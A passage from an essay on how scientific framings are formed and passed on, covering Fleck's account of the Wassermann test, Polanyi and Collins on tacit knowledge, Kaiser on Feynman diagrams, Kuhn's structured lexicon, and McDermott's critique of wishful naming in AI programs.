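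The students did not notice most of their mistakes. All but one of the 28 at some point took a trick card for a normal one, seeing a red six of spades, for example, as the six of hearts or an ordinary six of spades. Half of them at some point saw a compromise, such as a purple or brown card. Others became distressed, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Postman told Kuhn that even he found the trick cards acutely uncomfortable to look at, although he knew about them in advance. But students who had already worked out two or more trick cards recognised the next one in less than a third of the time the first had taken.

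Kuhn saw the playing-card experiment as a model of scientific discovery, in which people first fit an anomaly into their existing categories, then sense that something is wrong, and finally adjust the categories. He left open whether the resemblance was more than a metaphor. The experiment had no comparison group of people who had never seen playing cards, who would presumably have found a red spade as easy to identify as a black one. It also tested everyday familiarity, which differs from professional training.

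In a 2013 study that also included a comparison group, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for nodules, small lumps that may be early cancers. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, and an eye tracker showed that twelve of those twenty had looked straight at it.

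Both experts and beginners seem to have missed the gorilla because they were searching for nodules, although people often cite this result as proof that expertise makes people blind. The researchers also tested 25 people with no medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla. This group found 12 per cent of the nodules, compared with the radiologists' 55 per cent. Training may even have helped a little with noticing the gorilla, because if it made no difference, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all four people who noticed it would be radiologists.

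The study therefore supports Fleck's first claim but not his second. The chess experiments, in which a famous checkmate kept players from noticing a shorter one, are better evidence for the second claim, but they don't support it for grandmasters.

### Missing an object and missing a question

The radiologists who missed the gorilla saw it easily when the researchers showed them the image again. They had failed to notice an object, and someone who knew it was there could correct the failure by pointing.

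The nineteenth-century doctor who defined syphilis as the disease that mercury treats could see that a patient was getting worse on mercury, but his definition kept him from asking whether mercury sometimes fails against syphilis. Looking more carefully would not have helped, and a second doctor with the same definition would only have confirmed his conclusion. By contrast, a hospital could try to catch what one radiologist overlooks by having a second check each scan for anything odd.

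Experiments like the card and scan studies measure failures to notice objects. They work only when the experimenters know the right answer and the participants will accept it once they see it. They are therefore weak evidence about questions that a whole field has never asked, because nobody already knows the answers to those.

People can also think of a question and dismiss it too quickly. In 1905, at about the time that German researchers found a spiral bacterium in patients with syphilis, Aldo Castellani found one in patients with yaws, a tropical skin disease. The two looked the same under the microscope, and bacteriologists usually told species apart by appearance, but they also believed that every disease had its own germ. Castellani considered whether yaws and syphilis might be one disease, decided that they were not, and named a new species. It was easier for him to add a species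 than to give up a distinction between diseases. Microbiologists now class the two bacteria as subspecies of one species.

### The blood test for syphilis

The belief that each disease has its own germ was also behind the Wassermann test, Fleck's main example of how a collective creates a fact. He traced the test to a much older belief that syphilis made the blood foul. Engler and colleagues write that people of all social classes had believed this for centuries. Fleck called such a belief a proto-idea. It was too vague for scientists to call true or false, but they could use it to decide where to look.

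Researchers also had strong encouragement to look there. Syphilis was a shameful disease, the public wanted something done about it, and the German government wanted its scientists to outdo those of other nations. Fleck thought tuberculosis researchers did not face the same pressure because people saw that disease as romantic, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this claim controversial.

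August Wassermann published the test for syphilis in 1906 with Albert Neisser and Carl Bruck. Zalc (1986) points out in *Some comments on Fleck's interpretation of the bordet-wassermann reaction* that Jules Bordet and Octave Gengou had devised the procedure a few years earlier, and that Wassermann's contribution was to apply it to syphilis. For this reason, it is called the Bordet-Wassermann reaction in France and Belgium.

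The procedure depends on antibodies, substances in the blood that attach to a particular foreign material, called the antigen. When the two combine, they use up a third substance, complement, which all mammals have in their blood. None of this is visible, so laboratory workers add foreign red blood cells and antibodies against them. If any complement is left, the red cells burst. If the cells stay whole, something in the sample has already used up the complement, and the test is positive. A laboratory can use this method to look for antibodies in a patient if it has the antigen, or for the antigen if it has the antibodies.

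Wassermann's team looked for both the antigen and antibodies, and at first the antigen seemed far more promising. They reported finding it in 64 of 69 extracts from syphilitic tissue and in none of 14 extracts from other tissue. Fleck, quoted in Stump's *The Role of Skill in Experimentation* (1988), says that the search for antibodies gave positive results in barely 15 to 20 per cent of confirmed cases. Wassermann therefore played down the antibodies, which later became the basis of the working test.

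Nobody managed to reproduce the results for the antigen, and researchers soon found that extracts from healthy people could also test positive. The method had been weak from the start because no one could yet grow the syphilis germ in a pure culture. To obtain antibodies, Wassermann had injected monkeys with material from human patients, so the monkeys might have produced antibodies against human tissue as well as against the germ. Fleck thought that Wassermann knew about these problems but took the results as a first sign that his approach was promising.

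Wassermann's explanation of the antibody test was also wrong. He assumed that the patient's antibodies were attaching to material from the syphilis germ. Within two years, several teams found that the test still worked with extracts of healthy tissue, even ox heart, which contained no syphilis germs. Biochemists later traced the reaction to cardiolipin, a fatty substance in heart muscle and many other tissues. People with syphilis produce antibodies against it.

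Meanwhile the test kept improving, until it identified 70 to 90 per cent of confirmed cases. Laboratories tried different amounts of serum, made their extracts with alcohol instead of water, and learned how fast to dilute them. They also had to decide how to interpret samples in which only some of the red cells burst. Counting these as positive would catch more patients but would also give more healthy people a diagnosis of syphilis. Fleck considered the rise in the success rate the real invention of the test, but he could not say when it had happened or who was responsible.

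These changes also made it impossible to repeat the experiments of 1906. Even if someone had copied every step, later serologists would not have accepted the 14 negative samples as adequate controls or the 64 positive ones as proof of the antigen.

### The straight path in Wassermann's memory

Fleck compared Wassermann's early papers with what Wassermann wrote fifteen years later, and found that he no longer distinguished what he had intended from what had resulted. He remembered a winding process as a straight path towards a goal. The early papers showed how the work had actually gone, much as eye tracking showed that the chess players had misreported a search they had only just made.

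This kind of forgetting would hide a framing from the people best placed to reveal it. A scientist who remembers trying two approaches can tell a student that the field settled on one of them, and why. If he remembers only one, he will present it as the only one suited to the disease. The student will learn that serologists look for antibodies, but not that they once got better results by looking for something else, or that the reasoning behind the test was wrong. This can happen without anyone concealing anything. Old papers help less than one might expect. Fleck thought that later scientists read them with the current meanings of the words and mistake a different line of thought for an early version of their own.

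The historical evidence for Wassermann's forgetting is weaker than Fleck made it sound. Henk van den Belt re-examined the case in his thesis, *Spirochaetes, serology, and salvarsan* (1997), and again in *The Collective Construction of a Scientific Fact* (2011). He points out that in 1921 Wassermann was in a bitter public dispute over credit for the test with Bruck, his former collaborator, and Edmund Weil, a former critic. The participants had reason to describe the past in ways that supported their claims, and van den Belt thinks Fleck was naive to treat their statements as sincere memories. He finds it implausible that shared experience had distorted individual memories as badly as Fleck supposed.

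Letters or notebooks from before the quarrel might show what Wassermann remembered, but his statements from 1921 can't. The published history misleads students equally whether he had forgotten the indirect route his research took or left it out to win an argument. The difference does matter for Fleck's stronger claim, that scientists hide their framing from themselves, because if Wassermann left the route out deliberately, he hadn't hidden it from himself.

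Van den Belt also argues that Fleck misinterpreted the switch from antigen to antibodies, and that he described the test's development as though it had all taken place inside laboratories. Serologists also had to convince the doctors who treated patients. A doctor learned nothing new if the test agreed with his diagnosis, and he would doubt the test if it disagreed. Serologists solved this problem by involving doctors in the work, which changed both how laboratories carried out the test and what doctors wanted from it. On this account, Fleck's collective of serologists was too small, because it left out doctors who helped shape the test.

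Eva Hedfors is harsher, accusing Fleck of reading his sources selectively and using a confused notion of antibodies. She considers the Wassermann test an unfortunate basis for a theory of knowledge. Some of Fleck's other history is also questionable. He connected the discovery of sperm cells with the fall of political absolutism, arguing that people who had begun to think about free individuals could notice freely moving cells. But Antonie van Leeuwenhoek described sperm in 1677, almost forty years before the end of Louis XIV's absolute rule in France.

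Fleck's defenders can reply that van den Belt, who checked the case more closely than most, left its main outline intact. The research did start from false assumptions and go through detours and dead ends before it produced a usable test. The case remains good evidence that a respected method can have a history readers would never guess from its textbook description, though it is much weaker evidence of what Wassermann was thinking.

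### Active and passive elements

Some critics have also accused Fleck of contradicting himself. He held that facts exist only within a thought style, yet he called Wassermann's belief that he had found a specific reaction to the syphilis germ "completely mistaken". If a thought style determines its own facts, it is hard to see how its members could be wrong about them.

Fleck's answer depends on his distinction between active and passive elements. The arithmetic behind his example of atomic weights shows how the two fit together. Water contains about 7.937 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If each oxygen atom in water combines with two hydrogen atoms, then

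weight of hydrogen = weight of oxygen ÷ (2 × 7.937)

The table adds two cases to Fleck's own, one with a different number for oxygen and one with a different formula for water.

| Weight chosen for oxygen | Formula assumed for water | Resulting weight of hydrogen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | H₂O | 1.008 |
| 100 | H₂O | 6.30 |
| 16 | HO | 2.016 |

In the first two rows, an oxygen atom is 15.87 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom, so this ratio is passive. In the last row, the ratio is only half as large. That row uses the formula of John Dalton, who introduced atomic weights in the early nineteenth century and assumed that water contained one atom of each element because this was the simplest possibility. The "passive" ratio therefore also depends on an assumption about the formula, though Dalton's formula became harder to defend as chemists measured the volumes of gases that combine and compared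 more substances.

Even the choice of 16 defined a scale only on the assumption that all oxygen atoms weigh the same, and in 1929 chemists found that they do not. Physicists then used a scale based on the most common kind of oxygen atom, while chemists kept one based on the natural mixture, until both groups switched to carbon in 1961.

The same reasoning shows why Fleck did not contradict himself over Wassermann. Serologists contributed the belief that each germ has its own antibody, and nobody would have designed the test without it. But once they had the test, they could not settle by agreement whether ox heart would work in it. It did work, which contradicted their belief. People working within a thought style can therefore discover that part of it is wrong.

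This also counts against Fleck's claim that a thought style is almost always "absolutely compulsive" for its members. The serologists quickly found the problem themselves, partly because they had been trained to insist on control experiments. Other groups may be better at explaining away unwelcome results, but a framing can include habits that help people find its mistakes.

Some of Fleck's other examples show why the distinction is hard to apply. He called the use of alcohol in preparing extracts active and its usefulness passive. Similarly, he thought the concept of atoms came from the collective imagination, but that its usefulness does not depend on any individual. One can divide almost any statement this way in hindsight, but that gives little help to a researcher who wants to know which of her present beliefs she could give up. Fleck also wrote that nobody can completely separate the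 two kinds of element, either logically or historically. Stump objects that passive elements then can't explain what makes science objective, because no one can isolate them.

Stump prefers an idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that experimenters create effects that continue to work after the theory behind them has changed. For example, the inventors of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge, thought it caught an electrical fluid. Physicists no longer believe in the fluid, but they still use the device, which they now call a capacitor. Doctors likewise kept using the Wassermann test after its explanation had been abandoned. Stump thinks Fleck obscured this by grouping theories, social pressures and laboratory skill together under "thought style". Stump's criterion is easier to apply than Fleck's because one can check whether an effect has survived a change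 of theory, but it only helps in fields where researchers can produce effects reliably.

Fleck probably overestimated the active side in the search for the syphilis germ. In 1905 John Siegel and Fritz Schaudinn proposed different organisms as the cause. Fleck believed that if Siegel's organism had received enough support, medicine would have developed a different but equally coherent body of knowledge, with somewhat different boundaries for the disease. But both men used the same kinds of microscope and stain, and both had powerful institutional backing. Within half a year the great majority of scientists had sided with Schaudinn. Even van den Belt, who agrees with Fleck that culture shaped the modern concept of syphilis, finds Fleck's account of this dispute implausible.

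## What apprentices learn from a mentor without being told

The serologists who made the Wassermann test reliable had to learn how fast to dilute an extract and how to judge a tube in which only some of the red cells had burst. A newcomer could read about both skills, but would probably learn them faster by watching someone who used them every day. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought all science depends on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. If researchers also pass on framings without stating them, apprentices may learn those in the same way.

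### Polanyi's master and apprentice

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which he can do without being able to say how he keeps his balance. Physicists can say something about it. A cyclist who starts to tip steers into the fall, and the curve holds her up if its radius is

r = v²/(g tan θ)

where v is her speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ her angle from the vertical. At 5 degrees and 3 metres a second she needs a curve of about 10 metres, and at twice the speed one of about 42 metres. Nobody learns to ride from this formula, and most cyclists have never heard of it.

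Polanyi believed that such skills pass from person to person only by example. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes his claim that an apprentice who watches and copies a master "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including rules that the master does not know. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reprints the longer passage, which adds that the apprentice has to trust the master and imitate him uncritically. The master could not give her a reason for every step, because he takes some steps without knowing it.

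Apprentices in science copy more than manual skill. The sociologist Edward Shils, in *On the Tradition of Intellectuals*, quotes a 1946 passage in which Polanyi lists what students see when they watch a master at work. They see how he chooses problems and techniques, how he reacts to unexpected difficulties, what he says about other scientists' work, and which possibilities he keeps considering even though they come to nothing. Much of this list concerns what counts as a problem or a possible answer, so it describes a framing.

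Polanyi approved of this. He thought nobody could become a scientist without first accepting the premises of science unquestioningly, and that teachers should encourage criticism only within limits. But he expected the teacher's authority to fade as the student came into direct contact with nature and began to trust her own judgement. Fleck, by contrast, thought that even an expert never escapes the tradition. Yu explains in *Tradition, Authority and Originality in a Post-critical Perspective* that Polanyi also distinguished general authority, which lays down presuppositions, from specific authority, which imposes conclusions, and thought that only specific authority would destroy science. The distinction is less reassuring than Polanyi meant it to be, because a student who is free to draw her own conclusions from her teacher's presuppositions has still inherited his framing.

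Yu cites Harriet Zuckerman's study of Nobel laureates, seventeen of whom had trained under the physicists J. J. Thomson or Ernest Rutherford. Laureates widely agreed that specific knowledge was not the most valuable thing they learned from their masters. Some had known the literature on their problem better than the master did. Yu thinks they gained standards and a taste for deep problems instead. This is plausible, but famous scientists can also choose the ablest applicants, so we can't judge how much they taught by counting the laureates they trained. The laureates were also describing their training from memory decades later, much as Wassermann relied on memory when he described a straight path to his test.

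### A seminar with Thomas Kuhn

In *Thomas Kuhn*, Jed Buchwald (2016) recalls taking Kuhn's history of science course at Princeton in 1967 and then working as his research assistant. Kuhn assigned *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* but put little emphasis on it. He set hundreds of pages of old science each week and often dwelt on whichever passage looked oddest or least relevant. In a 1971 seminar on the history of thermodynamics, students had to work out how a text worked rather than summarise it, and anyone whose answer differed from Kuhn's had to defend it line by line. In regular meetings with Buchwald, Kuhn talked about the problems and mathematics of past physics, but not much about experiments.

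A student in that seminar would learn to read old physics very closely. She would also learn that a past science has a hidden structure, that finding this structure is the historian's job, and that a good summary is a failure. Kuhn conveyed all of this through his choice of readings and his reactions to students' work, without needing to say it. Buchwald writes that Kuhn's students also picked up the idea of incommensurability by example.

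The mentor's near-silence about experiments would have been the hardest part to notice. When a mentor argues against a question, the student at least learns that someone might ask it and can look for a better argument. But if he comments on every paragraph of her draft except the one about instruments, she will probably cut that paragraph from the next draft, and after a few years she may no longer think of writing it. This can happen even if the mentor doesn't disapprove of the topic. He may have had an hour for the meeting and spent it on what interested him.

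Buchwald eventually came to think that instruments are critical to how scientists sort things into kinds. He discussed this with Kuhn, who meant to work on measurement but never found the time. Buchwald also concluded that there had been no crisis in optics when Thomas Young proposed his wave theory of light, though Kuhn had cited Young as a scientist responding to one. But he kept looking for the unstated ways of working beneath old theories, which he describes as the most important thing Kuhn taught. A student can evidently reject some of a mentor's conclusions and still share the mentor's idea of what there is to find.

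Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi was wrong to see a common pattern in all the problems to which he applied his theory. Learning what a historian should look for differs from learning to ride a bicycle, because a cyclist who has learned badly falls off, but a scholar who has absorbed a poor sense of which questions matter may still have a long and successful career. Evidence about skills therefore doesn't automatically extend to framings.

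### Lasers that nobody could build from the papers

The British sociologist Harry Collins studied a skill in which success was easy to recognise. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one early in 1968, but the design stayed secret for two years. Most British scientists heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, and a full journal article followed in June. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build one, and he interviewed people at all of them. He later visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

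Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with the help of unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories learned from one another through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff. Collins counted twelve such links, four of which involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period. Every laboratory that taught others had a working laser. He twice heard of people who had failed after trying to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one. Yet anyone who had built the simpler version of the laser before could build another in only a few days.

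In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gave an example of what the written sources left out. A correct circuit diagram doesn't show how long the wires should be, and someone working from one would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode is then too long, and its inductance, which slows sudden changes in current, stops the laser from working. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one too.

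Laboratories could also pass on mistakes. One gave others the equations for the shape of its electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible and wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. The supposed need for precision is the closest thing in this study to an inherited framing, because it determined what the builders would accept as an electrode, although it was easy to refute by trying a cruder one.

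Some of the missing knowledge was secret. One scientist told Collins that he always told visitors the truth, but not the whole truth. Contact was not strictly necessary either, since a British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. Collins also admits that his case, a new device that people build by hand, was unusually suitable. Theorists in other surveys reported learning little outside formal channels such as journals. He replies that people may be unaware of a very important source. That may be true, but if so, no answer the theorists gave could have counted against his view.

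### The sapphire crystals

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a measurement that a group failed to make before it had learned from the experts and succeeded in making afterwards. Physicists who build detectors for gravitational waves want mirrors made of a material that vibrates for a long time when struck. They measure this by its quality factor, Q. The time a vibration takes to fall to half its size is

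t = Q ln 2/(πf)

where f is the frequency, about 40,000 vibrations a second for these crystals. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million, which means a halving time of about 37 minutes. (Collins mentions ringing times of tens of years, which seems to be a slip.) Nobody outside Moscow had got above roughly 50 million, or less than five minutes, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian results.

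In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and then a member of the Russian team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow team spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it without getting above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his laboratory's notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said.

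The Glasgow physicists believed him because they had watched him work, though most people would take what he said for an excuse, and they continued. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. In mid-June, after a 90-hour week in the laboratory, they measured a Q of over 100 million. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, and one of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

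Checkhov hung his crystals on fine Chinese silk, where the Glasgow team had used steel piano wire, and he kept the thread very short. The thread also needed grease. Braginsky's group had published that pork fat helped, but the right amount is hard to explain in writing. Checkhov sometimes used the grease from his own skin instead, running the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team copied this, found that only some people had suitable skin, and began recording whose grease they had used.

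The Glasgow team also learned when to believe a reading. Previously, they would have been tempted to accept a Q that several runs in a morning had repeated. Checkhov would go on for days, making tiny changes, before he believed such a result. He attributed a steady low value to a fault in the suspension, whereas they had been ready to attribute it to the crystal. They watched him work and adopted his view of what counts as an answer.

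The view was also sensible, because vibrations can leak away through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, but there are few ways to add energy to a crystal by accident. False low readings are therefore much more likely than false high ones. The Glasgow physicists took on this framing from someone they trusted, but they could have worked out a good argument for it at their desks.

Collins used the case to sort tacit knowledge into five kinds, though several of his examples fit more than one.

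| Kind | Why papers leave it out | Example from the sapphire work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room | Accepting a poorer vacuum for trial runs |
| Mismatched salience | Expert and learner attend to different variables, so neither raises the one that matters | The length of the thread |
| Ostensive | People can show it but not describe it | The right amount of grease |
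| Unrecognised | The expert does not know that it matters | Some features of the thread and clamp |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, as when they form sentences | None of importance |

Only the last kind might never be put into words, and it played no major part here. Most of the rest was tacit only in the sense that nobody had yet said it. Once someone noticed it, they could describe it, as Collins did. If mentors pass on framings in the same way, students could in principle discover them, and a visitor from another group would be well placed to help. Collins compares this to an anthropologist noticing customs that the locals take for granted.

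In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently reproduced the Russian results using tungsten wire, so visits were not the only way to succeed. Even if visits had been necessary, it would not follow that training closes off other views. Lydia Patton makes a related point about Kuhn in a chapter of Mizrahi's *The Kuhnian Image of Science* (2018). She argues that scientists may need training in a paradigm to access certain phenomena, but that this does not rule out a single paradigm that could give access to all of them.

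### Feynman diagrams and the limits of copying

Theoretical physics is a harder test of Polanyi's view, because theorists work on paper and might be expected to learn from it. At a 1948 meeting in the Pocono Mountains of Pennsylvania, Richard Feynman introduced a new way to calculate how electrons and light interact. He drew diagrams in which lines stand for particles and the points where lines meet stand for interactions. Each diagram represents one contribution to the answer, and a set of rules turns it into a formula. In quantum electrodynamics, the theory of these interactions, each extra pair of points makes a diagram's contribution roughly 137 times smaller, so a few simple diagrams give a good approximation.

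According to Physics Today's review of *Drawing Theories Apart*, few of Feynman's listeners understood him, and he was slow to publish. His diagrams spread largely through Freeman Dyson, a young British physicist who connected them with Julian Schwinger's rival method. In the autumn of 1948, Dyson arrived at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had just increased the number of postdoctoral theorists by 60 per cent. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the institute's new building was unfinished, so the theorists all shared one big office. They learned the diagrams there, then moved to other universities and taught their own students.

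In *Drawing Theories Apart*, the historian David Kaiser traces Feynman diagrams through archives, interviews and more than 500 articles. He calls their spread "dispersion" because physicists came to draw and use them differently as they spread. Feynman thought of them as pictures of particles moving through space and time, while Dyson treated them as a way to keep track of the terms in a calculation. Students tended to draw and use them as their advisers did, and the advisers worked on different problems. Physicists at Columbia used the diagrams for extremely precise calculations in electrodynamics. Those at Rochester used them to study mesons, particles that interact so strongly that adding more complicated diagrams does not reliably improve the answer. The diagrams were more useful there for working out which kinds of interaction were possible.

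By the early 1960s, Geoffrey Chew at Berkeley was using Feynman diagrams while rejecting quantum field theory, from which Dyson had derived the rules for them. Chew taught his students to treat all strongly interacting particles as equally fundamental. Physicists at Princeton taught many of the same techniques without adopting his programme.

Kaiser's history supports Polanyi on the value of personal contact, even in theoretical work. But each group passed on a slightly altered version of the technique, as Fleck would have expected. The contrast between Berkeley and Princeton also shows that people can pass on a technique without passing on a particular framing. Not every local difference came from imitation, though, since anyone who studied mesons would have had good reason to use the diagrams differently, whoever their teacher was.

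### Stephen Turner's objection

In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), the philosopher and sociologist Stephen Turner argues against the idea that members of a group share something hidden. People who explain conduct by a shared practice, presupposition or tacit rule assume that the same thing is in many heads and causes the members to act alike. They have to infer this thing from the similar conduct because nobody can observe it directly, but similar conduct can have different causes.

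Stephen Turner asks how tacit knowledge could pass from a master to an apprentice. The master cannot put it into words, or it would not be tacit. The apprentice sees only what the master does, and she has to form her own habits that produce similar results. Another apprentice, with a different past, may form different habits that work equally well. Nothing guarantees that the two acquire the same tacit knowledge, or that either acquires the master's. Turner concludes that there are only individual habits, which correction and practice have made similar enough for people to work together.

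Two experts matched the sliding block with the falling stone, though only one of them gave slopes any weight. A teacher who saw only their choices would think they had learned the same lesson.

Kuhn's remark that scientists state differing correspondence rules doesn't settle what they share, because three explanations predict the same disagreement. It could support Stephen Turner, since physicists who all carried the same rule might be expected to state it in similar ways. Kuhn's own explanation was that they share solved problems instead. They could also share a rule and be bad at describing it, much as most cyclists would give a poor account of how they balance.

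Seeing how people handle new cases would be more informative. Kuhn saw physicists agree when they faced unfamiliar problems, but that is not enough to show a shared framing. Their answers are usually right, and people can agree on a right answer without sharing anything hidden. A test would need problems with no known answer, and would have to check whether students of the same mentor agree about them more often than equally able students of different mentors do.

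Collins came to believe that some tacit knowledge belongs to society and not to individuals. Keith Taber, reviewing his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, explains that Collins compares the people in a society to the neurones in a brain, and sees individuals as parasites on what the society knows. This view doesn't require each person to hold an identical copy of the knowledge, but it leaves open how each person gains access to it, which is close to Stephen Turner's original question.

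A more modest reply to Stephen Turner's argument seems better, which is that a mentor's students can share a framing if they resemble one another, in what they notice and ignore, more than they resemble students trained elsewhere. People from the same town can likewise share an accent, which they picked up as children from those around them, although no two of them pronounce every vowel identically. Kuhn's exemplars fit this reply well because solved problems, drafts and diagrams are public. Students can all work from the same ones and correct one another, so no hidden object has to pass from one mind to another. Turner's argument still rules out stronger claims, such as that everyone in a thought collective perceives things through an identical thought style.

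### Telling absorption from choice

A student may leave her mentor's group sharing his view of which questions matter. She may have absorbed this view without noticing, or he may have given her good arguments for it. She may also have joined the group because she already agreed with him. An observer would therefore need to know what she thought before she arrived, and to compare her with similar students who went elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their views, such as which group had a free place.

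To trace what an apprentice learned from her mentor, an observer would need more than her own account. In his laser study, Collins warned against asking people directly where their tacit knowledge came from, and he repeated a theoretical physicist's remark that people forget within six months who gave them an idea. The observer would need records from the time, such as lists of assigned problems and drafts with the mentor's comments. He would also need to know which questions the mentor had passed over, and people rarely write those down.

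Arbitrary habits would be better evidence of a mentor's influence than sound ones, because a student could arrive at a sound habit on her own. Scholars who compare old manuscripts reason similarly. Two scribes can write the correct word independently, but if both make the same strange mistake, they were probably copying from a common source. A student who shares her mentor's insistence on needlessly precise electrodes is more likely to have learned it from him than a student who shares his correct view that long wires stop the laser from working.

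An observer could also watch what a student does when an argument for her framing fails. If she chose the framing because of that argument, she should at least reconsider it. One of Buchwald's historical cases comes close to this test. In Berlin in the late 1870s, Heinrich Hertz worked on electrical problems that his teacher, Hermann von Helmholtz, had assigned. He absorbed Helmholtz's approach so thoroughly that he solved a problem over which Helmholtz had stumbled. Years later, when Hertz produced electric waves in air, he first took them to be the kind that Helmholtz's approach implied, not the kind described by the British physicist James Clerk Maxwell. He eventually changed his mind about the waves, but he kept thinking about electric charge in a way that British theorists could not accept.

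Hertz's idea of charge is the best candidate for something he had absorbed, because he kept it after giving up the interpretation of the waves that had gone with it. But he may have considered the British idea of charge and rejected it for good reasons. A comparison of the two in a notebook from the time would be evidence that he made a choice. A notebook without one would prove little, since he might have weighed the two ideas without writing anything down, or never have seen that there was a choice.

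## How shared vocabulary builds assumptions into questions

Hertz and the British theorists both used the word "charge" but meant different things by it. Students learn such words early, from people who use them with confidence, and usually absorb the idea along with the word. Fleck thought they absorb a feeling as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that a technical term is "not only a name but also a slogan", with a "specific thought-charm" beyond its definition. He believed newcomers who master a field's terms gain a sense of mission, and he compared joining the specialists to a sacrament of initiation.

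If Fleck was right, someone who doubts that such a term refers to anything will struggle to get a hearing. People who use the term every day will think she hasn't understood it and will explain it to her again.

A framing is hardest to notice when researchers use its vocabulary to ask questions. Doctors who defined syphilis as the disease that mercury treats could argue about doses for years without anyone stating that they assumed this definition.

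### Kuhn's lexicon

Kuhn spent more than a decade on a book about how words and concepts change in science. When he died in 1996, he had drafted five of its nine chapters and part of a sixth. According to the *Editor's Introduction* to the published manuscript, the book's central idea is the structured lexicon, a framework of terms for kinds of things, usually arranged in a hierarchy.

People learn these terms in sets, as Johnny learned "swan", "goose" and "duck" at the zoo. Kuhn called such a group a contrast set, and thought none of its words has a meaning apart from the others. He also held that nothing can belong to two kinds unless one kind includes the other, as birds include swans. The platypus was hard to reconcile with this no-overlap principle. It had fur and a beak like a duck's, and European naturalists wondered whether it was a mammal, a bird, a reptile or a hoax. By posing the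 question this way, they assumed that the answer was on their list, which zoologists eventually had to change.

The central terms of a mature science, such as "mass" and "force", have no contrast set like "goose" and "swan", so students learn them together with a law. Kuhn argued that nobody can learn what Newton meant by force without learning f = ma, so a student who learns the word also acquires a belief about nature. She can't easily doubt the law while using the word in Newton's sense, just as a physicist who uses Ohm's law to define resistance can't doubt Ohm's law.

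Kuhn concluded that a lexicon commits its users to a set of possible worlds, and that ordinary research consists of finding out which of them is actual. Researchers can't ask about a world outside the set until somebody changes the vocabulary. He also thought people seldom notice this, because the categories of their first language feel natural and inevitable, at least until they learn a second.

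### "Planet" before and after Copernicus

Claudius Ptolemy's astronomy, which became standard in Europe in the twelfth century, placed a motionless Earth at the centre. "Planet" comes from the Greek for "wanderer" and meant a light that changes its place among the stars, so the Sun and the Moon counted as planets. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves and that the Sun is near the centre.

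| Body | In Ptolemy's astronomy | After Copernicus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mars | Planet | Planet |
| Sun | Planet | The body that planets circle |
| Moon | Planet | Satellite of a planet |
| Earth | The fixed centre | Planet |
| Number of planets then known | 7 | 6 |

Copernicus changed the meaning of "planet" as well as which bodies it covers. The word had grouped bodies by how they look from the ground, and it now groups them by what they circle. The usual summary of the change, that planets went round the Earth for Ptolemy and round the Sun for Copernicus, therefore uses "planet" in two senses. The Earth is a planet in the modern sense, so the first half of the summary would have the Earth going round itself if "planet" were read that way.

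"Do other planets have moons?" is an obvious question for anyone who thinks of the Earth as a planet with a moon. A follower of Ptolemy had no natural way to ask it, because he counted the Moon as a planet. He could have asked whether any planet circles another, but nothing in his astronomy would have prompted him to.

Kuhn credited Copernicus with adding the category of satellite, though the word came later. When Galileo found four bodies circling Jupiter in 1610, he reported them using the existing word "planets", and Johannes Kepler called them satellites soon afterwards. Astronomers could also discuss a moving Earth long before Copernicus, and Ptolemy had argued that the Earth does not turn. People can therefore ask about things they have no specific word for, but vocabulary makes some questions shorter and more obvious than others, and busy people mostly ask those.

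Kuhn came to a similar view late in his career. He thought that scientists on opposite sides of a live dispute can always understand each other because they share most of their training. On this view, incommensurability affects small clusters of related terms, and it looks total only to a historian reading texts from centuries earlier. People can also learn a second lexicon the way they learn a second language, even where exact translation fails.

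### Programs named after what they should do

Unlike astronomers, who could check "planet" against the sky, programmers can give a piece of code any name without changing how it runs. The American computer scientist Drew McDermott thought this had done real damage to artificial intelligence. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) made fun of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes the code will do. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he was supposed to show, and the person he is most likely to mislead is himself. McDermott advised him to call it "G0034" and see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 understands something. He could also name it after its mechanism, such as "NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER". Other people could then see his theory, that understanding consists of finding where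 networks of nodes intersect, and judge whether it was plausible.

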